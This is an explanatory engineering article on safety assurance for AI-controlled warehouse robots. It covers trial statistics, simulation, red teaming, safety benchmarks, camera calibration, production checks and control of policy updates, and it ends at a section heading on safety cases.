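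NVIDIA mentions several kinds of approval that are easy to confuse. The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept of the trailer-loading example, which is not the same as certifying a forklift in a real loading area. NVIDIA describes the underlying operating system as certified to automotive safety standards, and the isolated part of the chip as capable of SIL 3. Neither statement covers how often the cameras miss people. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory checks how other companies build the platform into their products, but an outside body still has to certify the whole system. Agility is using the laboratory for Digit, including its AI components, but Digit did not yet have its final certification when NVIDIA wrote its account.

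### Whether AI should carry safety functions

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman accepts that AI can choose a robot's routes and steer it around congestion, but he doesn't think it should be responsible for safety. Bearman is the chief administrative officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to SupplyChainBrain. He wants a separate system to stop the robot according to fixed rules that engineers can verify. He argues that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, and that a mistake comparable to a chatbot's invented answer could involve a 3,000-pound vehicle near workers.

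His argument is strongest where a simple measurement is enough. Engineers can list the ways a scanner and a relay fail, and they have decades of failure rates for such parts. But a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time for the same image, so the contrast between predictable rules and unpredictable AI is not quite right. Nobody knows, though, which of the countless possible images the network will get wrong.

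Fixed rules also protect only against hazards their designers considered. Bearman describes a 2018 accident in New Jersey in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot worked as designed, and a distance scanner would not have stopped it. Bearman concludes that each site needs its own risk assessment, which could have led the warehouse to put aerosol cans in closed containers, without any AI.

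NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that safety methods for structured workplaces no longer work once robots leave their cages, and that AI-driven safety is the solution. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, presenting FORT Robotics' view, expects models that detect people to define the next generation of warehouse safety. Both companies sell the technology they recommend, and Bearman's company also has a commercial interest in how buyers judge robots.

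The best technical argument for learned perception is that robots have to treat people differently from shelves. A laser scanner reacts to any object, but the warehouse robot has to reach into shelves, so if it stopped for everything within 2.03 m, it could never pick up a tote. Engineers can shrink the protective zone near known shelves, but then a worker kneeling beside a shelf loses protection too. A sensor that can distinguish the worker from the tote allows the robot to work close to totes while keeping a longer protective distance from people. Radio tags on workers' vests could also do this without AI, but they would not protect visitors or anyone who forgot their vest.

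Learned perception may well be necessary for robots to work closely with people without fences, but that does not make it reliable enough to protect them by itself. Neither Bearman nor NVIDIA gives a measured miss rate, and testing alone cannot realistically confirm a miss rate as low as one in ten million. Where a robot could crush someone it fails to detect, a learned detector should not be the only thing that triggers the stop.

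A detector that works alongside a scanner has an easier target to meet. If the scanner misses one approach in 10,000 and the detector misses no more than one in 1,000 of those, together they miss no more than one in ten million. To support the detector's miss rate with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss, instead of the 30 million needed for a detector working alone. But only approaches that the scanner misses count towards the 3,000, so the maker has to stage them, with people behind pallets, above the scanner's beam or close against a shelf. The result applies to the warehouse only if these scenes resemble the ones in which the scanner misses real workers.

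## Testing the whole robot and judging how much evidence is enough

The 3,000 staged approaches test only the robot's person detector. Even if the detector finds a kneeling worker, the robot can still hit them because the stop command arrives late, the robot is in mid-stride, or the tote in its hands swings forward. Only tests of the whole robot reveal such combinations. These tests are also the slowest and most dangerous to run, so it makes sense to find as many faults as possible with faster, safer tests first.

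### Five kinds of test, in order

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures and written scenes | Whether a model recognises a hazard when someone asks about it | Whether the robot avoids that hazard while it works |
| Simulation | How the policy behaves over thousands of complete tasks, including dangerous ones | Real friction, sensor noise and the true force of a contact |
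| Hardware in the loop | Whether the robot's real computers and controllers react in time to simulated sensor signals | Whether the robot keeps its balance or how hard it hits |
| Staged trials with dummies | Stopping distances, contact forces and falls of the real robot | How people react, and scenes that nobody thought to stage |
| Supervised work | Behaviour in ordinary conditions, including some that nobody foresaw | Rare harms, because an affordable number of hours contains few or none |

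Question-and-answer tests such as ASIMOV are fast and put nobody at risk, but the model being tested never moves anything. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that such tests miss cases where the danger depends on what the robot does next. For example, "close the laptop" is a safe request only if the robot first removes the scissors lying on the keyboard.

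For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the warehouse robot's safety controller, main computer and motor drives to a simulator that supplies the scanner and camera signals. They can then delay a message or overload the computer a thousand times overnight, with nobody nearby, and check whether the stop command still reaches the drives within the 0.2 s assumed in calculating the protective distance.

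In a staged trial, a dummy with force sensors kneels behind a pallet or moves on a rail at walking speed. The dummy has to look like a person to the cameras and the scanner, since a detector may find a plastic figure easier or harder to recognise than a worker in overalls. It never turns round suddenly or grabs the tote, but real staff do both during supervised work, where someone stands by to stop the robot. When the supervisor steps in, nobody learns what the robot would have done, so the maker should count the intervention as a possible violation until a replay in simulation suggests otherwise.

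### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of ending in a violation, and the trials don't affect one another. The probability that n trials in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many clean trials rule out a given p with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`, so `n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)`

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 3 minutes a trial |
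|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per trial is below p takes about n = 3/p trials without a violation. The same rule works for hours, because the probability of no violation in T hours at a constant rate λ is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Showing that a robot causes less than one violation per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a violation, or 411 years for one warehouse robot.

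The 95% means only that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 299 trials would happen at most 5% of the time. A robot with a violation rate of exactly 1% can still pass by luck. If the maker makes ineffective changes after each failed run and repeats the test, the robot has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A test report should therefore list every attempt, including those that ended early.

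The test can also fail a good robot. One with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. To allow for this, the maker can run a longer test that permits one violation, which takes 473 trials for the same 1% limit. The maker has to choose the longer test before starting, because extending a test after seeing a violation gives the robot a second chance to pass.

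### Why new tasks, places and software break the calculation

The formula applies only if the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure. If the testers put the same dummy in the same spot 299 times, they have mostly tested one scene.

A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate a test result. Suppose the robot violates a requirement in 0.1% of tote tasks and 5% of kit tasks. If kits make up one task in twenty, the overall rate is about 0.35%, which meets a 1% limit. If the customer later raises the share of kits to half, the rate rises to about 2.6%, even though the robot is unchanged. A different floor or different lighting in a new building can also invalidate the result.

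The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the most careful evaluations of robot policies on real hardware. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations with policies trained for a single task. The comparison used 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the policies ran in random order, and the people running the trials did not know which one was in control. Before each trial, they arranged the objects on the table to match a reference image laid over the live camera picture.

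Policies given the broad training and then trained further on a specific task did better overall than single-task policies, and needed three to five times less data to learn a new task. In simulation, they clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, textures and camera positions were changed. The gap between two policies under one set of conditions is therefore a poor guide to the gap under another.

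Some changes had unexpected effects. When one of these policies had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 ordinary runs. This fault did not appear under the changed conditions, which should have been harder.

Strictly, each new version of a robot's policy starts with no clean trials, and counting earlier trials towards it requires a separate justification. Barreiros and colleagues note that their statistics apply to the particular trained models they tested. Training again on the same data would produce different weights, and they did not measure how much the results would vary. They also found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. In a smaller simulated experiment, correcting it made little difference under ordinary conditions but improved the results under changed ones. A maker that repeated only its ordinary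 tests after such a correction would have missed the improvement.

Even this study, which measured success rather than safety, had too few real trials to show much about rare events. It gave each policy 50 real trials per task and condition, and Barreiros and colleagues calculate that 50 trials generally leave an uncertainty range 20 to 30 percentage points wide. If all 50 trials pass without a violation, the true violation rate could still be almost 6%.

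Its quality check is worth copying. Other staff rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. At that error rate, testers would misjudge about seven of 299 safety trials, and missing a single violation can make a failed test look clean. Wherever possible, the verdict on whether a trial was clean should therefore rest on data from force sensors and outside cameras.

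### Adding simulated trials to a few real ones

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but running more of them doesn't remove the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor has too much grip, ten thousand runs will all have the same fault. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method called SureSim. Testers run a small random sample of scenes both on the real robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. They then adjust the simulated average by the average difference between the real and simulated results for the paired scenes.

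Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on average over all simulated scenes. In the paired scenes, it scores 0.78 in simulation and 0.70 on the real robot. The simulator overstates the score by 0.08, so the corrected estimate is 0.72.

In the experiments, a robot arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% uncertainty range for one policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same precision from real trials alone would have taken at least a quarter more effort, and for a second policy the saving was about a fifth. When the testers restricted the second policy to three starting positions, success in simulation no longer tracked success in reality, and the method saved no effort.

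This gain is modest, and probably about what testers should expect. The range stopped shrinking after a few hundred extra simulations because the 60 real trials limited how well the testers knew the simulator's error. The limit is much tighter for rare violations. If one real trial in 1,000 ends in a violation, 60 pairs will contain no real violations 94% of the time, and the correction will then miss any real hazard that the simulator leaves out. Testers should therefore not expect the method to replace most of the 2,995 trials.

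### Learned simulators and red teaming

Conventional simulators need a three-dimensional model of every object and a description of how it moves, which are laborious to produce for a rain poncho or a half-open bag. Choromanski and colleagues instead used a learned world model, which they made by further training Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates what the four cameras would record next. The policy responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

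They compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately. It also ranked changes by how much they would hurt a policy, with new objects worst, then new backgrounds, then extra clutter. Its predicted success rates were too low. So a maker could use such a model to choose between two versions of a policy, but not to state how often either one fails.

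It can also support red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for situations that make the robot behave unsafely. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into pictures of ordinary scenes and kept the cases where neither the picture nor the request alone revealed the danger. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same.

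The generated videos still contain errors, such as objects that appear from nowhere, and they often show contact with small objects incorrectly. At eight seconds, they are also too short to show a trip down an aisle. Sinha and colleagues raise the deeper problem that world models struggle to predict situations missing from their training data. Few training videos show a 130 kg robot falling on someone, so a world model may predict such a fall poorly.

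Red teaming looks for unsafe behaviours but, unlike the 299 trials, does not measure how often they occur. A team that produces 12 unsafe behaviours in 100 attempts has not measured a violation rate of 12%, because it chose the hardest scenes it could think of. If it finds nothing, the maker learns only that these people found nothing in the time they had. Red teaming is still worth doing, as the attacks in the RoboGuard tests show. Sinha and colleagues call it standard practice for AI systems but still new in robotics. The warehouse robot's red team should include shift supervisors, who know which shortcuts staff take when an order is late.

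### Completed tasks that were not safe

Most robot benchmarks record only whether the object ended up in the right place. Several groups published tests in 2026 that score safety separately. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Separating the two kinds of failure matters because a robot that gives up and puts the tote down fails much more safely than one that drops it.

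*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe solution and a tempting unsafe one. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. In others, the hazard lies in the path or in how the object comes to rest. Four policies completed the task in 33.7% of all runs but did so safely in only 9.8% of all runs, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

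Adding a general reminder to work safely barely changed this. Describing the specific hazard in the instruction reduced safe successes to 5.9%, mainly because the policies completed fewer tasks. A maker that plans to address a known hazard by adding a sentence to the prompt should test that sentence first.

The tasks contain traps by design, so 71% is not an estimate for ordinary work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an estimate by adding safety checks to tasks from two existing simulated benchmarks. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks still broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit. Many of these violations were small, since pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm counts as one. The scenes also contain no people. In a small test on a real arm,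 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, which suggests that the problem is not confined to simulators.

A low violation rate can also mean that the robot did very little. In *SafeStage*, the policy that least often ended in a dangerous state completed only 11% of its tasks. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports how often the robot touches a relevant object at all. The warehouse maker needs to report a similar figure with its 299 clean trials, such as the number in which the robot picked up the tote.

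Some of the unsafe behaviour seems fairly easy to train away. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe runs, all successful, from one policy and trained it to prefer the safe run in each pair. On a set of tabletop tasks, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### Scoring by severity

A count of violations gives a nudged box the same weight as a crushed hand. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) similarly criticises collision rates for including harmless contact. Fan and colleagues address this with a severity index, which for most measurements runs from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit. If the limit is 200 N, a contact of 201 N scores close to 0 and one of 500 N scores 1. Of the nine policies on the kitchen tasks, the one with the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of runs) had the worst severity score.

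The index measures how far the robot exceeded a limit, not how badly someone would be hurt. A cup tilted to 30 degrees gets the same score as a 400 N blow, so for the warehouse robot, the weights have to come from the injuries in the risk assessment. The table compares two invented robots over 10,000 test tasks, with injuries estimated using dummies.

| | Weight | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
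| Tasks completed | | 9,950 | 9,500 |
| Damaged goods | 1 | 40 | 400 |
| Bruises | 100 | 3 | 10 |
| Permanent injuries | 10,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted harm | | 20,340 | 1,400 |

Robot A completes 99.5% of its tasks and robot B 95%, so a buyer who compares success rates will choose A. If the two permanent injuries A caused happened while it was completing tasks, they don't lower its success rate. When harm is weighted by severity, A does nearly 15 times as much as B.

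The weights are a value judgement, but B ranks ahead under any weighting that treats a permanent injury as worse than about five bruises.

The small numbers are harder to defend because, by the zero-failure formula, no permanent injuries in 10,000 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, which is higher than the rate observed for A. A single weighted total hides this uncertainty and allows fewer damaged boxes to offset a severe injury. It seems better to set a separate limit for each level of severity and calculate how many trials without a failure are needed to support each limit. Developers can then use the total to choose what to fix first. Sinha and colleagues also call for safety metrics split by severity.

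### Whether scenario coverage can replace operating hours

No developer will run three million hours of tests before selling the first robot. The alternative is to list the dangerous scenarios, estimate how often each occurs, and test each one directly.

This can save a lot of time. Suppose the robot meets a worker kneeling behind a pallet once every 100 hours, and the maker allows one collision with such a worker per million hours. A million hours contain 10,000 of these encounters, so at most one in 10,000 may end in a collision. Showing that takes 29,956 trials without a collision, or about 1,500 hours at three minutes each, instead of three million hours. Most operating hours are uneventful, and driving down the same empty aisle again adds almost no evidence about how the robot behaves around kneeling workers.

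The saving depends on the estimate that staff kneel there once every 100 hours. If they kneel there once every 10 hours, the same trials support a limit ten times weaker. Every other dangerous scenario also needs a share of the allowance, so the full programme would be considerably larger.

The most important objection is that a scenario missing from the list gets no trials. If a mechanic slides out from under a conveyor on a low trolley once every 10,000 hours, and the robot injures the mechanic one time in ten, the robot will cause ten injuries per million hours. That is ten times the allowance, but the coverage report will still show 100% if this scenario isn't on the list. Red teaming and hazard analysis reduce the number of missing scenarios, but neither can show that none remain.

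Operating hours include encounters with the mechanic at the rate they really occur. It takes about 30,000 hours, a hundredth of the three million, to have a 95% chance of at least one such encounter. Supervised operation is therefore a practical way to discover scenarios, though it is far too slow for measuring rare harms. Someone still has to notice the encounter, because nothing happens nine times out of ten.

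The maker can also estimate how often robots will meet kinds of encounter that have not yet been logged. In the Good–Turing method, which biologists use to estimate undiscovered species, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose the supervisors log 5,000 encounters with people and sort them into kinds, 25 of which have occurred only once. About 0.5% of future encounters will be of a kind that nobody has logged. At 10 encounters an hour, each robot will meet one on average every 20 hours, which is one working day for the robot.

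That figure depends on how finely the supervisors sort the encounters, and it counts a mechanic on a trolley the same as a visitor in an unusual hat. But it should fall as the log grows. If it stays at one a day, the maker has good reason to keep the supervisors in the hall, no matter how many of the listed scenarios the robot has passed.

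## Quality engineering and control of changes

The supervisors' log and the 299 clean trials come from particular robots, and customers will receive different ones. Suppose 5% of the robots that leave the factory have a badly aligned camera. If the maker runs every trial on one carefully built prototype, more trials will never reveal the problem. A sample of ten production robots would miss it 60% of the time. By the same formula as for trials, the maker needs to check 59 robots and find no bad camera to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% have the fault.

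### Why the prototype's results may not transfer

Makers often build prototypes by a different process from the one they use in production. According to *BotQ*, the American company Figure's account of its humanoid factory, Figure machined many prototype parts from solid metal. For its production model it switched to processes such as casting and moulding, and parts that had taken over a week to machine now take under 20 seconds to make. The new parts may be just as good, but tests on the prototype did not include them.

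Two robots of the same model can also respond differently to the same command. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a policy to move a box onto a desk with a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm. The policy succeeded in 98% of 50 attempts, but in only 18% on a second arm of the same model with the same controller. One arm dated from 2022 and the other from 2024, and the same command moved them by different amounts. A replayed movement was 6.3 mm off on the first arm and 32.6 mm off on the second. The group then trained the policy to predict the arm's movement instead of the command, and spent about a minute measuring how the arm responds to commands. The policy then succeeded in 84% of attempts on the second arm.

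Two arms are too few to show how much a production run varies, but a drop of 80 percentage points is a good reason to spread the safety trials over many robots. As a similar precaution, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained its policies on data from a fleet of AgiBot G2 robots and tested them on two robots that had supplied none of that data, with 60 trials per task on each.

### Camera alignment from design to warehouse

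The warehouse robot has a camera 1.6 m above the floor to detect people. Suppose its software estimates a person's distance from the angle φ at which the camera looks down at the point where they touch the floor:

`distance = 1.6 / tan φ`

For someone 2.5 m away, φ is 32.6°. If the camera has tipped down by 1° and the software still uses the old angle, it calculates 31.6° and a distance of 2.6 m. With a tilt of 2°, the estimate is 2.7 m, and the speed filter described earlier would let the robot come 0.2 m too close.

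None of this triggers a fault, because the camera delivers sharp images on time, its voltage is normal, and the self-test passes. The learned policy keeps producing movements, but they are worse. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early error spreads by altering the inputs of later stages. A technician who notices dropped parts might therefore replace the gripper, even though the error began at an earlier stage.

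Models differ in how much misalignment they tolerate. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine vision-language-action models through 881,500 simulated attempts, changing only the robot's hardware and setup. Twisting the fixed camera by 5° made almost no difference to the model π0.5, but cut the success rate of another, X-VLA, from 97.8% to 32.2% on one group of tasks. π0.5 was sensitive to misalignment of the camera on the robot's wrist. It still succeeded about 91% of the time with that camera 4° and 10 mm out of place, but only 37% of the time at 8° and 20 mm.

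The group also rotated the robot's movements by 10° relative to its camera, as an error in the stored calibration could. The average success rate of eight models fell from 93% to 75%. One of the models had been trained on varied camera views. This training helped when the camera was moved but not with the rotation error, because the images looked normal.

These are simulations, and the levels of misalignment do not come from measurements of robots in use. On a real arm in *Shadow* (2025), calibration errors of about 1 cm and 5° cut success from 98% to 64% on a mug task and from 76% to 16% on a hexagon task. By contrast, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) lost only 0.43 percentage points in simulation with errors of about 2 cm and 2°. The effect also depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot with a moved camera succeeded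 in 30 of 30 attempts with a laptop lid but only 14 of 30 with a headphone stand, which needs finer alignment. A limit that suits totes may therefore be too loose for kits, and the maker has to check it again for each new policy.

The maker can control the alignment at four stages. The limits below are invented.

| Stage | What the maker does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design failure analysis | Lists a tilted camera as a failure, with loose screws, a bent bracket and heat as causes; adds locating pins to the bracket | 1° over the robot's life |
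| Production control plan | Tightens the bracket screws with a tool that logs every torque | Within 10% of the set torque |
| End-of-line test | Has the robot photograph a board at a known position, then touch marked points on it | 0.3° |
| Field check | Has the robot photograph a marker on its charging dock every day | Recalibrate above 0.6°, stop work above 1° |

In the design failure analysis, engineers usually rate each failure for its severity, how often its causes occur and how likely existing checks are to detect it. The tilted camera gets a bad rating for detection, which justifies the work in the other rows. The pins reduce the variation in alignment from robot to robot. If its standard deviation were 0.4°, about 6 of 500 robots would be more than 1° off after assembly. At 0.25°, there would probably be none.

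The control plan also has to state what happens after a bad reading, for example that the factory holds every robot built since the last good reading. The test station can also be wrong. If someone knocks the board out of place by 0.5°, every robot will pass with the same hidden error, so the factory needs to check the station regularly with a reference camera.

Recalibrating a camera in the field by updating its stored angle corrects the distance formula, but a policy that works directly from the images still gets a different view from the one it learned. A technician may have to move the camera back, or software can compensate for the change. In *Homeward* (2026), which uses software, errors of up to 10 mm and 1° in the original camera's calibration lowered performance by at most 3.2 percentage points in simulation.

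Robot makers now publish some details of their production tests. Figure reported in April 2026 that it had built over 350 of its third-generation humanoids. Each robot goes through more than 50 inspection points during assembly and over 80 functional tests at the end, along with thousands of squats, shoulder presses and jogging cycles to expose early failures. More than 80% pass the first time. The Chinese maker Leju puts each robot through 77 inspections and 41 scenario tests, according to Shenzhen Government Online. JAKA Robotics measures the joints of each arm and stores corrections in its controller.

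A buyer can learn little from the number of tests without knowing their pass/fail limits. The buyer should ask what the factory measures, which readings cause a robot to fail, and whether any test runs the learned policy.

### A reliable robot can still be dangerous

Suppose the warehouse robot needs all 30 of its actuators, and each has a 99.9% chance of getting through a 20-hour shift without failing. If the failures are independent, the robot's chance is

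`0.999³⁰ = 0.970`, or about 97%.

One robot would then fail about every 34 days, and a fleet of 500 would have about 15 failures a day. To get the whole robot to 99.9%, each actuator would need about 99.997%.

Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, uses the same multiplication to argue against humanoids, which he says have about 200 degrees of freedom. If each were 99.9% reliable over a shift, the robot would have an 82% chance of finishing it. Brandt is the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells simpler arms, and his count of 200 looks high, since Figure's 9,000 actuators for some 350 robots work out at about 26 per robot. The calculation also leaves out shared causes of failure, such as a bad batch of grease that could damage dozens of actuators in the same week.

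Reliability measures how often a robot does its job without failing, while safety depends on what happens to people. A robot that develops a joint fault every week is unreliable, but if it puts its tote down, crouches and switches itself off each time, nobody gets hurt. Another robot might run for three years without a fault and hand people every box cutter blade first. A reliability report would rank the second robot far ahead. Engineers can even make a robot more reliable by making it less safe, for example by raising the motor current at which an arm shuts down. The arm then stops less often, including when it has trapped someone's hand.

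On a biped, the two are harder to separate, because a failed joint can cause a fall. Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation* argues that preventing falls requires at least PL c in controlled workplaces and PL e where a fall could cause serious injury. PL c permits at most three dangerous failures per million hours. The actuators above fail about 1,500 times per million robot hours, so if every failure caused a fall, the rate would be 500 times the PL c limit. The maker needs much better actuators or a robot that can lower itself after one joint fails.

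### One record from hazard to field measurement

The engineer who sets the torque of a camera screw may never have read the hazard analysis. A traceability record links the torque setting to that analysis. In the example of the kneeling worker, the record could contain these entries.

| Link | Entry | Main discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot walks into someone kneeling behind a pallet | Behavioural safety |
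| Requirement | Detect anyone within 5 m if a quarter of the body is visible; distance error at most 0.1 m at 2.5 m | Behavioural safety and AI assurance |
| Layer | The learned detector and the laser scanner can each trigger the stop | Functional safety |
| Test | 3,000 staged approaches that the scanner misses, spread over 60 robots | AI assurance |
| Production check | Camera within 0.3°, with the screw torques on file | Quality engineering |
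| Field measurement | Daily reading from the dock marker | Quality engineering |

The University of York's *Defining safety requirements* describes the top of such a record, where engineers start with broad requirements based on how hazards arise and then refine them. Factories already keep much of the information at the bottom. Figure's production software records the parts in each robot and their test results. At a plant in Beijing, each of the more than 1,000 parts in a robot has its own "ID card", according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The middle is probably the hardest to fill because it connects departments that use different software.

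The record is useful in both directions. If a supplier wants to change the bracket, the maker can find out which hazards depend on it. After an accident, an investigator can start from the hazard and look up that robot's camera readings, screws and software. An empty cell is also a warning, because a hazard with no production check may depend on something nobody measures after the prototype.

### What belongs in a model release

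A factory should treat a new set of model weights with the same care as a gearbox from a supplier, which it would not accept unlabelled. Each release needs a version number, an owner, an approval and a fixed list of everything it contains, because the weights alone do not determine how the robot behaves.

| Item | What can happen if it changes alone |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining on the same data produces a policy that behaves differently |
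| Training and test data | Developers test on images they have already used for training |
| Prompts | An added warning makes the robot complete fewer tasks |
| Monitor thresholds | A threshold set for the old detector rejects people the new one finds |
| Firmware and controller settings | The arm moves further than the policy expects |
| Hardware revision and calibration | A new bracket shifts the camera's view |
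| Operating domain | The robot accepts a task that the new policy performs badly |

Firmware changes can also make a robot fail. When Lee and colleagues made one controller setting 1.5 times as strong, their original policy's success rate fell from 98% to 0% because the arm reached too far. In simulations by Cui and colleagues, slowing the control loop from 20 to 10 cycles a second cut one model's success rate on one group of tasks from 96% to 14%.

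The monograph *Physical AI* treats the assembled system under its intended workload as the unit to validate. Three policy versions, two firmware versions and two camera brackets can be combined into 12 different systems. The maker can approve a few of these combinations and block the rest. In a design from a survey also titled *Physical AI*, each robot undergoes a compatibility check before a new policy becomes active and keeps its current version if the check fails.

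Standards give some guidance on what to measure. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general software quality model to AI. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains that the standard had to redefine functional correctness because AI systems usually don't give correct results in every circumstance. ISO has sent a second edition to its members for comment and is revising ISO/IEC 25058, the companion document on measurement. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning. These standards give a maker and its suppliers common terms, but the maker still has to decide how many examples of kneeling people the training data need and how many early gripper openings are acceptable.

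### Judging a policy update

The maker can judge each change in six steps:

1. List every difference between the old and new releases, including those that developers consider harmless.
2. Use the traceability record to find the requirements that each difference could affect. New policy weights could affect every requirement that depends on the policy.
3. Choose the tests to repeat, and always include those for the most severe hazards.
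4. Set a regression limit for each test before running it, meaning how much worse a result may get.
5. Release the update to a few robots.
6. Keep the old release ready and decide in advance what will trigger a return to it.

Suppose the operating domain now includes kitting and handing over harmless items such as tape rolls. The robot still puts dangerous objects on the bench. The developers train the policy on 400 more hours of kitting. When kitting, the robot should open its gripper as soon as a part touches the tray, but after the extra training it also opens its gripper too early in handovers, before the worker's fingers have closed around the item. The hazard analysis lists this as an unsafe command, and the maker permits it in fewer than 1% of handovers of harmless items.

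| Test | Current policy | Update | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kits assembled correctly | 91% | 96% | At least 90% |
| Early gripper openings in 473 handovers | 1 | 4 | At most 1 |
| Dangerous objects handed over in 299 requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protective stops per hour | 3.0 | 3.1 | At most 4.0 |

The update fails on handovers. If kits make up 95% of the robot's tasks, overall success still rises by nearly five percentage points, so a single average would have hidden the problem. The difference between one early opening and four could be chance, but the maker needs evidence that the update itself meets the limit, not just a lack of proof that it is worse.

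The maker could add a lock that opens the gripper only when the wrist sensor detects a pull. This is quick, but a new safeguard can introduce hazards, as Agility Robotics found with Digit's external safety controller. If the wrist sensor is zeroed incorrectly, the lock might stay closed while the worker pulls on a 130 kg biped. It seems better to release the update for kitting only, block handovers with a control outside the policy, and retrain with more handover recordings. The update would then have a narrower operating domain than the previous release.

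For the limited release, the maker should pick robots that differ, such as the oldest, the newest and one whose camera is close to its limit. Five robots run for a total of 1,400 hours in two weeks, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in about 470 hours. Results for each group of robots matter more than the fleet average, which would still rise if ten robots with an old bracket dropped from 96% to 40% while the other 490 improved by two points.

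Figure can send new behaviours to its whole fleet at the same time. This is convenient for urgent repairs but risky for ordinary updates. If an update causes one injury per 10,000 hours of operation, a fleet of 500 robots would, on average, cause its first injury within a day, while five robots would take 100 days.

Rolling back a bad update limits the damage only if the rollback works. The robot should switch versions while it is seated and empty-handed. If the firmware has changed since the old policy was in use, the two may never have been tested together, so the maker has to store and restore the complete release. Workers may also have got used to the new behaviour, and a sudden change in how the robot hands things over can surprise them.

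### Frequent updates and slow recertification

Suppose a robot maker produces a new policy every week and an outside assessment takes three months. By the time the assessor approves one version, the maker has produced 13 more. It can hold back the updates, ship them without assessment, or change what the assessment covers.

Delaying an update has drawbacks, especially if the update helps the robot detect kneeling workers or closes a security hole. But weekly releases mean 52 rounds of testing a year. A bad version could pass any of them by luck, and developers who reuse the same test scenes will start to tune the policy to those scenes.

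Keeping the policy out of the safety functions avoids much of the reassessment after a policy change. If a scanner and a separate controller trigger the protective stop, a new policy does not change their failure rates, and the assessor need not examine them again. The maker still has to check how often the robot needs the stop under the new policy, and whether the new movements make the robot harder to stop without a fall. A learned detector that triggers the stop is part of a safety function, so the maker should probably change it much less often than the policy.

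For the remaining changes, the maker and the assessor can agree on a plan in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises such plans for AI-enabled medical devices. Each plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. In Europe, such a plan would fit the Machinery Regulation's rule on foreseen updates, though the Regulation sets out no comparable procedure.

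A change that sounds small can have large effects. If the change is "raise the detector's threshold by up to 0.05", testers can measure the effects across the whole range. "Retrain the policy on new kitting recordings" sounds just as modest, but in the example above it changed how the robot let go of a tape roll. A retraining plan therefore has to list the behaviours that must stay the same, with a test and a limit for each. It should also require fresh test scenes and require that any new task, hardware revision or failed limit go back to the assessor.

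## Deciding on release and expanding deployment in stages

A retraining plan governs later changes, but someone must first decide whether any robots may start work. That person needs a safety case that sets out both the evidence for each claim and the remaining doubts.

### A short safety case for ten robots

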